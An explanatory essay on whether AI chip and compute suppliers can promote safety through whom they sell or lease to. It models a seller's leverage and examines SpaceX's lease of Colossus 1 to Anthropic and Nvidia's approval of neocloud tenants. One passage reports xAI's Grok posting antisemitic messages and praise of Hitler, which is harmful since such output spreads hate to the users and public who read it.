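# Can AI hardware companies that also advance AI capabilities promote safety through their choice of customers?

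## Who sells AI hardware, and what gives a seller leverage over a buyer

Modern AI systems run on AI accelerators, chips built to do the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run a model. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies buy these chips or rent their processing power, called compute, by the hour. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, need very large amounts of compute, so whoever controls the supply has some influence over who builds advanced AI and how quickly.

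Several of the companies that control the supply of AI hardware also do capability research, which is work that makes AI systems more capable, such as designing faster chips or training new models. Their ordinary business speeds AI up, but they might also be able to make it safer through their choice of customers, for instance by favouring developers that test their models for dangerous abilities before release and guard them against theft. A hardware company decides who may buy from it, and also what it buys or guarantees itself. It may buy factory capacity or a stake in a customer, or promise to rent any capacity that a customer fails to rent out.

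The idea adapts an older argument about public policy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. A large data centre is hard to hide. A chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and they come from very few suppliers. The paper's "policymakers" include decision-makers at AI companies as well as governments, and it describes using compute to steer which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. A seller does this on a small scale through allocation, which means deciding who receives scarce chips, how many and when.

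Sastry and colleagues also listed dangers, including the concentration of power and the incentive for excluded parties to evade controls or build their own supply chain. Both dangers look worse when the gatekeeper is a private company that competes with some of its customers. Diane Coyle, an economist and co-author of the paper, hoped for nearly the opposite of private gatekeeping. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper for the public, she said that monitoring hardware would help competition authorities limit the market power of the biggest technology companies.

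### The supply chain

AI chip designers seldom make the chips they design. Nvidia is by far the largest designer. It supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and has about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second by volume, mostly with TPUs for its own data centres, followed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

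These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's theoretical peak speed differs from its speed in use, and for most of the estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end.

Chip designers send their blueprints to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all types of chips.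 TSMC has almost no competition in leading-edge AI chips, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on it. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three had effectively sold out. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, a step that was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into machines.

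Most of those machines go to cloud companies, which rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Newer firms called neoclouds do little except buy AI accelerators and rent them out. CoreWeave, the best known, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years and became one of the ten largest cloud providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

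AI developers are at the end of the supply chain, and many of them own hardly any hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

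Several companies, including Microsoft and Alibaba, both supply compute to others and train their own models. The table shows five of them at different points in the supply chain.

| Company | Compute it supplies | Models it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Accelerators, sold to clouds, server makers and developers | Nemotron |
| Google | TPUs, rented through its cloud and now also sold | Gemini |
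| Amazon | Trainium chips, rented through its cloud | Nova |
| Huawei | Ascend chips, mainly for Chinese buyers | Pangu |
| SpaceX | Space in its own AI data centres | Grok, through xAI |

Google is the largest owner of the five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs make up almost 4 million of them. SpaceX joined the group by acquiring xAI, until then the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). SpaceX has since begun to rent capacity to Anthropic and Google. Huawei matters most where American chips are hard to get. It makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and they are weaker. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the two gaps and estimated that Huawei's total output of compute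 is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

A company's place in the supply chain affects what it can ask for. TSMC and ASML are the hardest to replace, but they are several steps away from any developer and would have trouble telling which wafers end up training which models. A cloud company knows who its customers are and roughly how much compute they use, but they can often switch to another cloud. Nvidia is between these positions in the chain, and often sells to a cloud company rather than to the developer whose conduct is at issue. A safety demand then has to go through the cloud company, which is why Nvidia's approval of its customers' customers matters.

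### The levers

A hardware company has seven main ways to treat one buyer differently from another.

- Choice of customer: the seller decides whom to take on at all, and can look for developers whose safety practice it trusts. Careful developers then hold more of the world's chips than they otherwise would.
- Place in the queue: when orders exceed output, somebody has to wait. The seller turns nobody away, yet a developer whose chips come six months late may train its next model six months late as well.
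- Price: a discount rewards a practice and a surcharge penalises its absence. Either one has to be large enough to show up in a budget of billions.
- Finance: the seller can invest in a buyer, lend to it, or guarantee to rent its unused capacity. A neocloud that borrows to buy chips may care more about the guarantee, which reassures its lenders, than about the price of the chips.
- Contract terms: the seller can attach a condition of sale, a duty that the buyer accepts in order to receive the hardware, with a remedy if the buyer breaks it. Without the remedy it is only a request.
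- Technical support: large clusters need engineers, spare parts, software updates and early details of the next chip. The seller can give these freely or grudgingly, and can go on doing so for years after delivery.
- Refusal: the seller declines to supply. Competition lawyers call this a refusal to deal, and the law limits how a dominant company may use it.

A hardware company can also gain leverage, less directly, through what it buys. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more production of substrates, the layered bases that connect a chip to its circuit board. Such agreements give the company more leverage over its customers by securing parts that rival designers might otherwise have had, but it still has to pay for its commitments if it later decides to sell less. Customers can also try to secure supply further up the chain.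 Memory is so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Once a seller has delivered its chips, it can only threaten to withhold future orders, support and software. Chips can stay useful for years. Epoch AI analyzed leading AI chips from Nvidia's V100 onward and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. By contrast, a company that rents out compute keeps the chips and can, in principle, end the arrangement whenever the contract allows.

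### A simple model of leverage

Leverage is the most that a buyer would give up to avoid losing a particular supplier. In the simplest case it has two parts, the extra price of the next-best supply and the cost of waiting for it:

L = (A − P) + m × d

Here P is the seller's price for the order, and A is the price of the same computing power from the next-best source, including the cost of moving software across. The delay lasts m months, and each month costs the buyer d. The buyer accepts a safety condition only if C, the cost of complying with it, is less than L, and otherwise buys elsewhere.

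An invented example shows how much a seller's leverage can vary. A developer wants to place a $4 billion order, and each month of delay costs it $0.3 billion through lost sales and a weaker competitive position. In the first case, the only alternative costs 20% more and arrives six months late. In the second, a close rival of the seller charges 2% more and delivers one month late.

| | Distant alternative | Close rival |
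|---|---|---|
| Extra price | $0.8bn | $0.08bn |
| Cost of delay | $1.8bn | $0.3bn |
| Buyer's loss (L) | $2.6bn | $0.38bn |

Suppose the seller demands that the developer hold back each new model for two months while outsiders test it, and this happens once. At $0.3 billion a month, the delay costs the developer $0.6 billion. The developer accepts the condition in the first case and turns down the deal in the second, even though the seller, its chips and its principles are the same in both.

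Delay accounts for more than two-thirds of the loss in the first case, and it is probably the larger part of real losses too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute in 2026, so a $4 billion order is about one month of its spending. A six-month delay is about an eighth of the 3.9 years that a leading chip stays in use at the frontier. The AI computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so by the time a late batch arrives, other buyers' batches have grown.

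A buyer's next-best supplier may depend on the same manufacturers as its current one. Custom chips, which a company designs for its own workloads, are growing nearly three times as fast as chips sold on the open market and should reach 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, according to a forecast cited by Tom's Hardware. But TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A buyer that switches from Nvidia to Google's TPUs still waits on the same foundry and the same three memory makers. The delay can therefore stay long even when the two designers' prices are close.

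Several things reduce the seller's usable leverage below L, including price. A buyer that stands to lose $2.6 billion would accept a surcharge of up to that amount, but each dollar of compliance cost lowers the maximum surcharge by a dollar. The two-month testing rule, for example, lowers it to $2 billion. A safety condition therefore costs the seller money even when the buyer has no other supplier, and a seller that already charges the most the buyer will pay can add such a condition only by lowering its price.

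The seller's leverage also depends on whether the developer believes the threat. If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the seller would refuse to sell, its expected loss from rejecting the two-month rule falls from $2.6 billion to $0.65 billion, barely more than the $0.6 billion the rule would cost. The developer might also accept the rule and then ignore it, which is to its advantage whenever the seller rarely checks or has no remedy for violations.

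Buyers most readily accept the conditions of sale that are easiest to meet, and a condition may be easy to meet because the developer already does what it requires. The seller can then point to a signed contract that hasn't changed what the developer does.

### Shortage and glut

The seller's loss from refusing the same hypothetical $4 billion order depends on whether chips are scarce. In a shortage, the seller can sell the chips to the next company in line at the same price, so it loses little beyond some goodwill. In a glut, no other buyer is waiting. At a gross margin of 70% (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods), the chips would have cost $1.2 billion to make, so the seller gives up $2.8 billion of profit. If it has already built the chips or committed to buying the parts, it cannot save the $1.2 billion either.

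The margin in the example is close to Nvidia's. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so losing a $4 billion order would mean about $3 billion of lost profit. Its data centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so the order would be under 4% of one quarter's sales. Nvidia could absorb that loss, but for a young chip company one such order might be most of the year's sales. Losing the orders of the largest cloud companies would be harder for Nvidia to absorb. These companies own most of the world's AI compute, and all except Google have acquired most of theirs from Nvidia, while designing chips that could replace Nvidia's.

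In the model, the seller can threaten the buyer with a loss of $2.6 billion during a shortage, at almost no cost to itself. During a glut, it would have to give up $2.8 billion to inflict a loss of $0.38 billion, so no buyer would believe the threat. Scarcity therefore makes the threat both larger and more credible. A promise to put safety first costs the seller least when chips are short, and keeping it becomes expensive later, when chips are plentiful and the threat has lost most of its force.

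AI hardware is still in short supply at the end of 2026. Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the shortage led Anthropic to make subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI to begin closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. Developers that are rationing compute among paying customers would concede a lot to a seller in exchange for earlier delivery.

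Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, called the situation "transitory" in *Ways to think about token pricing*, with a trillion dollars or more of data centre spending on the way and models and chips becoming more efficient. He argued that the crunch in the first half of 2026 came from sudden demand for a single use, software development. Both views can be right on different timescales. Memory factories take years to build, which favours Epoch AI's forecast for 2027, but the forecast doesn't rule out a glut after that. The supply of alternatives is growing too. Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the size of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

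However, shortage also has a drawback for safety. Chips that a seller refuses to one developer go to another buyer, so the refusal changes who holds the world's compute but not the total. This displacement, in which chips or buyers move elsewhere in response to a seller's choice, cancels part of the choice's effect. The next buyer may be no more careful than the first, or may be a cloud provider that rents the same chips to the developer the seller refused.

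AI hardware sellers also have customers other than frontier developers. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading frontier developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under a third of the world total of roughly 20 million implied by its figure for Google. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A seller that refuses a frontier developer therefore loses little revenue, because it has plenty of other buyers. Some of the chips may then go to uses far from the frontier, which would slow frontier work a little. But the refused developer can try to rent from the large stock of compute that others hold.

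### Four questions for every case

Whether a particular deal, refusal or proposal could promote safety depends on four things. The first is the kind of leverage involved and what the company wanted to achieve with it. A seller may move a customer up the queue because that customer pays more, refuse one because a government forbids the sale, or attach a condition because it worries about what the customer will build. Any of these actions could have been taken for another reason, so a refusal alone is not evidence that the seller cares about safety.

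The second question is whether the buyer could get compute elsewhere, at what price and after what delay. The alternatives include rented compute as well as purchased chips, and also the chips that the seller's refusal frees for other customers.

The third is whether the seller's promise is a credible commitment, meaning one that others can rely on because breaking it would hurt the seller or be impossible. A seller can easily abandon a published statement of values, but a contract that a customer or an outside body can enforce is harder to abandon, provided that somebody can tell when the seller has broken it.

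The last question is whether a developer changed its safety practice by running a test, delaying a release, tightening its security or dropping a project it would otherwise have pursued.

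## SpaceX's lease of a data centre to Anthropic and the claimed right to take it back

In May 2026, SpaceX rented an entire data centre to Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he had agreed after satisfying himself that Anthropic's work was good for humanity, and he claimed a right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI did harm. If both statements are accurate, SpaceX vetted its customer and also put a condition on the lease. SpaceX also trains Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude models.

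SpaceX acquired the data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, when it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. At about that time, Musk was calling Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" on X, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity.

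Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, collected Musk's posts explaining the deal. Musk wrote that he had met senior Anthropic staff the week before to find out how they make sure that Claude benefits people, and that their answers had impressed him. He was then content to lease Colossus 1, since xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. In another post he compared the deal to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites and said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

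### What the companies put in writing

Anthropic's announcement did not give the price, the length or the terms for ending the lease. SpaceX disclosed the first terms on May 20 in its filing to list its shares, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total over three years. The terms then changed twice in public documents, which the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

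| Document | Monthly fee | Total if nobody cancels | When either side may give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing, May 20 | $1.25bn | Nearly $45bn | No waiting period stated |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 12 | $1.25bn | $43.75bn to $46.25bn | After the first three months |
| Anthropic's filing, October 26 | About $3.1bn at full delivery | Up to $120.5bn | From January 2027 and March 2027, under two agreements |

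In late May, Musk wrote that SpaceX had made no multi-year commitment, only a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a contradiction of the filing. The June prospectus mostly reconciles the two. Three months followed by 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, and the payments through May 2029 are what Anthropic would owe if neither side gave notice.

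The harm clause does not appear in the press release or in any terms that either company has published, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contained it. SpaceX has not included the contracts in its filings. On May 29, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, asked whether the company had considered filing them. SpaceX's lawyers replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. They wrote that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

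A harm clause could still exist in the unpublished text, but Anthropic's own filing is evidence against it. A company about to sell shares has to disclose material risks, and a right for SpaceX to switch off $3.1 billion a month of compute without notice would surely be one. Anthropic mentioned only one way the agreements can end, the 90-day right, which either side can use without giving a reason.

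### The first 180 days

SpaceX didn't take the compute back when the 180 days ran out in early November 2026, and by then it had agreed to supply much more. In September, 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, relayed a Reuters report that the agreements had grown to as much as $84.5 billion. By late October the figure was $120.5 billion. That sum is a maximum, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) pointed out on November 20, and Anthropic may pay far less.

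The October terms also postponed the earliest dates on which SpaceX can end the two agreements, to early April 2027 for one and the end of May for the other. In the spring, Musk had written that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's," because SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight. Supply did stay tight, but SpaceX still sold Anthropic a longer guarantee.

If a Claude model did serious damage in December 2026, the published terms would give SpaceX no way to recover the capacity for about four months. Only an unpublished clause could let it do so sooner. If SpaceX valued being able to exit quickly on safety grounds, it would have had good reason to add such a clause to the October amendments and make it public.

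Musk had meanwhile cooled on Anthropic again, at least in public. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), published on November 11, he ridiculed the company's fears about AI and warned that it could itself create the superintelligence it feared. It is hard to name a graver harm to humanity than the one people usually fear from superintelligence. A taunt on social media isn't a finding under a contract, but Musk evidently saw no conflict between saying this and continuing to lease the data centre to Anthropic.

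### How the clause would work as a safety instrument

Musk's post didn't specify who decides whether harm has occurred or what evidence would be enough, and it included no warning period or appeal. Willison presumed that Musk would decide, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, said "it's less about the actual provision" than about "who's running the provision". He put the chance that the deal would survive two years at 80%, and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

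The trigger is narrow as well as vague. It covers what the AI does, so it applies only after the damage. Training a dangerous model, skipping tests or letting thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would not obviously count by themselves. It is also unclear whether an AI "engages in actions" when a criminal uses it as a tool.

One could argue that vagueness helps, since a tenant that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. Whether it does depends on how closely the landlord's decisions follow the tenant's conduct. The model of leverage in the previous section can be extended to show this. Let L again be what the developer would lose along with its supplier, p the chance of losing the supplier if the developer is careless, and q the chance if it is careful. The amount that the threat makes it worth spending on care is then

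(p − q) × L

If carelessness raises the chance of losing the compute from 5% to 25%, the invented developer that stood to lose $2.6 billion gains $0.52 billion by being careful. That is substantial, but slightly less than the $0.6 billion that two months of outside testing would cost it. If the chance is 20% either way, because the landlord will take the compute back when it wants the chips or changes its mind, the developer gains nothing by being careful, though the threat is just as frightening. Munster's 20% seems to be mostly this kind of risk.

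An ordinary right to cancel for any reason already lets SpaceX leave a harmful customer, as long as it can wait out the notice period. A harm clause could let it leave without notice, and could also make clear to the tenant in advance which conduct would lose it the compute. The clause would have to be specific to give that warning, with a named judge and a standard of evidence. Musk's version, if it is in the contract, might let SpaceX leave faster, but it gives Anthropic little guidance on how to behave.

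Taking back Colossus under such a clause would not shut Claude down. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has built software that moves work between different suppliers' chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It could keep a disputed model running on another company's machines and cut something else. Losing SpaceX's capacity would leave Anthropic with less AI to sell and less computing power for research, so it would punish the company more than it would stop a particular model.

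### Commercial and safety motives

The commercial case for the lease was strong even without any concern for safety. Colossus 1 was a poor place to train Grok because its connections to two other SpaceX campuses more than ten miles away were slow, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), and the building held an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips. Training a large model spreads one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link or chip delays the rest. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, splits into many small separate jobs and tolerates mixed hardware much better. The site therefore suited Anthropic, which had more users than it could serve.

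SpaceX also needed the money and the customer. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter. Three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate came to $3.75 billion. Analysts told Roytburg that the deal had more to do with the coming share sale than with Anthropic, since it gave SpaceX a famous first tenant to show investors. One of them, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research, said the profit margin would be high because SpaceX had already paid for the data centre and its main remaining cost was electricity. He guessed that the deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but the actual price was about four times that.

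The safety motive may still have been real. Musk gave both reasons in the same post, and they are compatible if SpaceX wanted a tenant for commercial reasons but he would have turned down one that failed his inspection. Telling the two motives apart requires a case where they conflict. The clearest would be SpaceX turning away a developer that could pay because its safety practices were poor. Charging a more careful developer less would also be evidence of a safety motive, as would written criteria from the meetings with Anthropic's staff, especially if SpaceX then applied them to other customers.

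The known terms of SpaceX's other leases favour the commercial reading. SpaceX agreed to rent compute to Google for about $920 million a month, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), and to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Google's contract has the same 90-day exit after the end of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, and Reflection's has a similar one. The exit therefore looks like SpaceX's standard term for renting out spare capacity. A reclaim policy would in any case be less effective with Reflection, because its stated aim is to release models that anyone can download. Taking back the computers that trained a model would not stop people from using it after its release.

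The price supports the same conclusion. Anthropic told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It didn't name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, observed that SpaceX received almost exactly that sum from its largest customer in the same quarter. If these were the same payments, Anthropic paid extra to get compute quickly and received no discount for being careful.

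Musk's own explanations of the exit have been commercial too. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that he wrote in June that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end. He had wanted a short term, he wrote, because "we might need the compute back at some point". If his reason had been safety, he might have said that he wanted to see how Anthropic behaved.

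### A landlord that competes with its tenant

SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic now also rents capacity. A finding that Claude had harmed humanity would weaken a rival and free hundreds of thousands of GPUs for SpaceX's own use, so Anthropic could never be sure that such a finding was sincere. Musk has tried to reassure Anthropic. He promised a "reasonable off-ramp" if the lease ended, and by July he was saying that he would not sabotage the company, Begeek reported. He made these statements on social media and can withdraw them as easily as he withdrew his earlier "evil" remark.

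The rent has since biased SpaceX against finding harm, whereas the worry in the spring was that a rival would be too quick to find it. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk had told engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, and he was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. With this much rent at stake, SpaceX may be too slow to find harm, particularly if there is a glut of compute and it can't find another tenant at the same price.

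xAI's own safety record makes it a weak judge of other developers. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X, and xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave xAI a D in its AI Safety Index and Anthropic a C+, the highest grade it awarded. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

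Colossus 1 has itself been credibly accused of causing harm. xAI powered the site with gas turbines that at first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls, because it classed them as temporary. Willison cited reports that link the turbines to a rise in hospital admissions. SpaceX could still be right about Anthropic despite this record. It could make its judgement more believable by handing the decision to someone else, such as an outside evaluator with no stake in Grok, but Musk hasn't proposed this.

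### SpaceX's leverage and Anthropic's conduct

SpaceX has a lot of leverage over Anthropic, at least for a while. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX in the third quarter were about $5 billion, half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. If that compute supported half of Anthropic's $17 billion in sales that quarter, losing it would cost Anthropic about $2.9 billion in revenue a month and save $1.7 billion in rent. The net loss would be roughly $1.2 billion a month until Anthropic found a replacement. This estimate is probably too high, because SpaceX charges a premium, so half the spending buys less than half the computing. It also leaves out any damage to research.

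Replacing the SpaceX data centre will take time. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, but $213.8 billion of that either can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as its partners securing loans, buildings and permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that $213.8 billion after September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors drew attention to the gap between that date and January, when SpaceX can start to give notice. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies whose only business is AI data centres, which, if true, would delay some of the alternatives further.

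SpaceX could use a right to cancel the lease to ask for expensive safety measures, but the investor Chamath Palihapitiya expects it to ask for more money. He argued on a podcast in November that SpaceX could cancel during a shortage and offer the same capacity back at two or three times the price, and that Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that either company can cancel, so SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap. The exchange, reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), was entirely about price.

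There is no sign so far that Anthropic has run an extra test, delayed a release or tightened its security because of the lease. It did tie a commercial change to the deal, raising usage limits for customers of its coding tool, Claude Code, and of its Opus models. In his meetings with Anthropic's staff, Musk examined what the company already did. He came away impressed, so he had little reason to ask for anything new.

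His choice of tenant could still have done some good if it gave compute to a more careful developer. People disagree about whether Anthropic is one, and any benefit also depends on who would otherwise have had Colossus 1. SpaceX told the regulator that it would have used the capacity for another customer or its own models. If the alternative was Grok, the lease moved a large cluster from a developer graded D to one graded C+. But SpaceX soon took on Google and Reflection as customers too, and it kept training Grok 5, so the lease to Anthropic didn't visibly displace any other developer.

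## Nvidia's approval of its customers' customers, and what competition law allows

Unlike SpaceX, Nvidia often supplies developers indirectly, through cloud companies that rent out its chips. According to press reports, in 2026 it told some of these companies to rent only to tenants it approved, and later it wanted the names of neoclouds' customers before sending the neoclouds any chips. A seller that wanted to keep compute away from careless developers would need much the same powers.

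### How Nvidia shares out scarce chips

Most of what outsiders know about Nvidia's criteria comes from its executives' remarks and from press reports. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang has always kept a close eye on which cloud customers get chips. On an earnings call in February 2024, Huang said that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that wasn't ready. In August 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said that the sites Nvidia supports with its own credit should have "visible, durable demand", according to Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Both tests concern whether the buyer can put the chips to work and keep paying for them.

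Nvidia will have to do a lot of rationing. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling next year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. If she meant a doubling of revenue, customers will have to wait for about 15% of what they want or buy it from another supplier. She expected supply to stay short until at least early 2028.

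Kress also called Nvidia "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", and listed Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic as models that run on its chips. This neutrality is a selling point because lenders are more willing to finance Nvidia's chips if almost any developer could take them over from a tenant that fails. A policy of turning developers away would leave fewer possible replacements.

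Competitors have accused Nvidia of using a less neutral criterion. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that buyers feared late deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to other suppliers. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour neoclouds over the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, because hyperscalers design their own chips. Hyperscalers still provided $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

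### The AI Compute Partnership

Neoclouds have trouble borrowing because lenders usually want one creditworthy tenant to lease the whole building for years, and the start-ups that rent from neoclouds can't do that. In July 2026, Nvidia offered to stand in for that tenant through its AI Compute Partnership programme. Kress explained how the programme works on the August call, and Nvidia (2026) describes it in its quarterly filing.

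1. The neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to pay a minimum rent for part of the new capacity whether or not it uses it.
2. The neocloud shows this promise to lenders, who put up the money. Nvidia itself makes no loan.
3. The neocloud looks for other tenants. When it finds one that will pay more, it can take the capacity back from Nvidia, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks accordingly.
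4. If certain criteria are met, Nvidia also receives a share of what the other tenants pay above the minimum. Kress said that Nvidia would "get paid twice", first for the chips and then from the rent.

Nvidia named two Australian companies as early partners. Sharon AI planned to install up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus up to 170,000 at a campus in Batam, Indonesia. Together, these would be nearly as many GPUs as Colossus 1 holds. In *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*, James (2026) described the arrangement as optional, so a neocloud that could borrow without help could still buy chips without the arrangement.

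In late August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some participants they could rent only to customers it approved, a condition Nvidia's announcement had not mentioned. Nvidia had also signalled that it would rather see capacity spread among several smaller AI firms than let to one large buyer. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) summarised the report and Reuters' account of it.

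A guarantor has ordinary business reasons to care who the tenants are. If one large tenant fails, all the rent stops at once, whereas ten small tenants are unlikely to fail together. Small firms also can't design their own chips. Chen (2026) wrote in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* that the programme would reduce Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers. Spreading chips among small firms might slow the largest developers slightly, but it also creates more developers whose safety practices someone would have to check.

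Because of the guarantee, Nvidia can lose money by turning a tenant away. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia guarantees a neocloud $600 million a year and is entitled to a quarter of any rent above that. If a developer pays $1 billion, Nvidia pays nothing and receives $100 million. If Nvidia vetoes that developer and no other tenant appears, Nvidia owes $600 million. The veto therefore costs Nvidia $700 million a year, minus whatever the compute is worth to it. Nvidia could use the compute to train its own models, in which case keeping a careless developer out would speed up Nvidia's capability research.

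Existing contracts also limit a veto. Converge Digest listed 102 of Sharon AI's 132 megawatts of capacity as already sold. Approval rules introduced after those sales could affect only the other 30 megawatts until the contracts ended.

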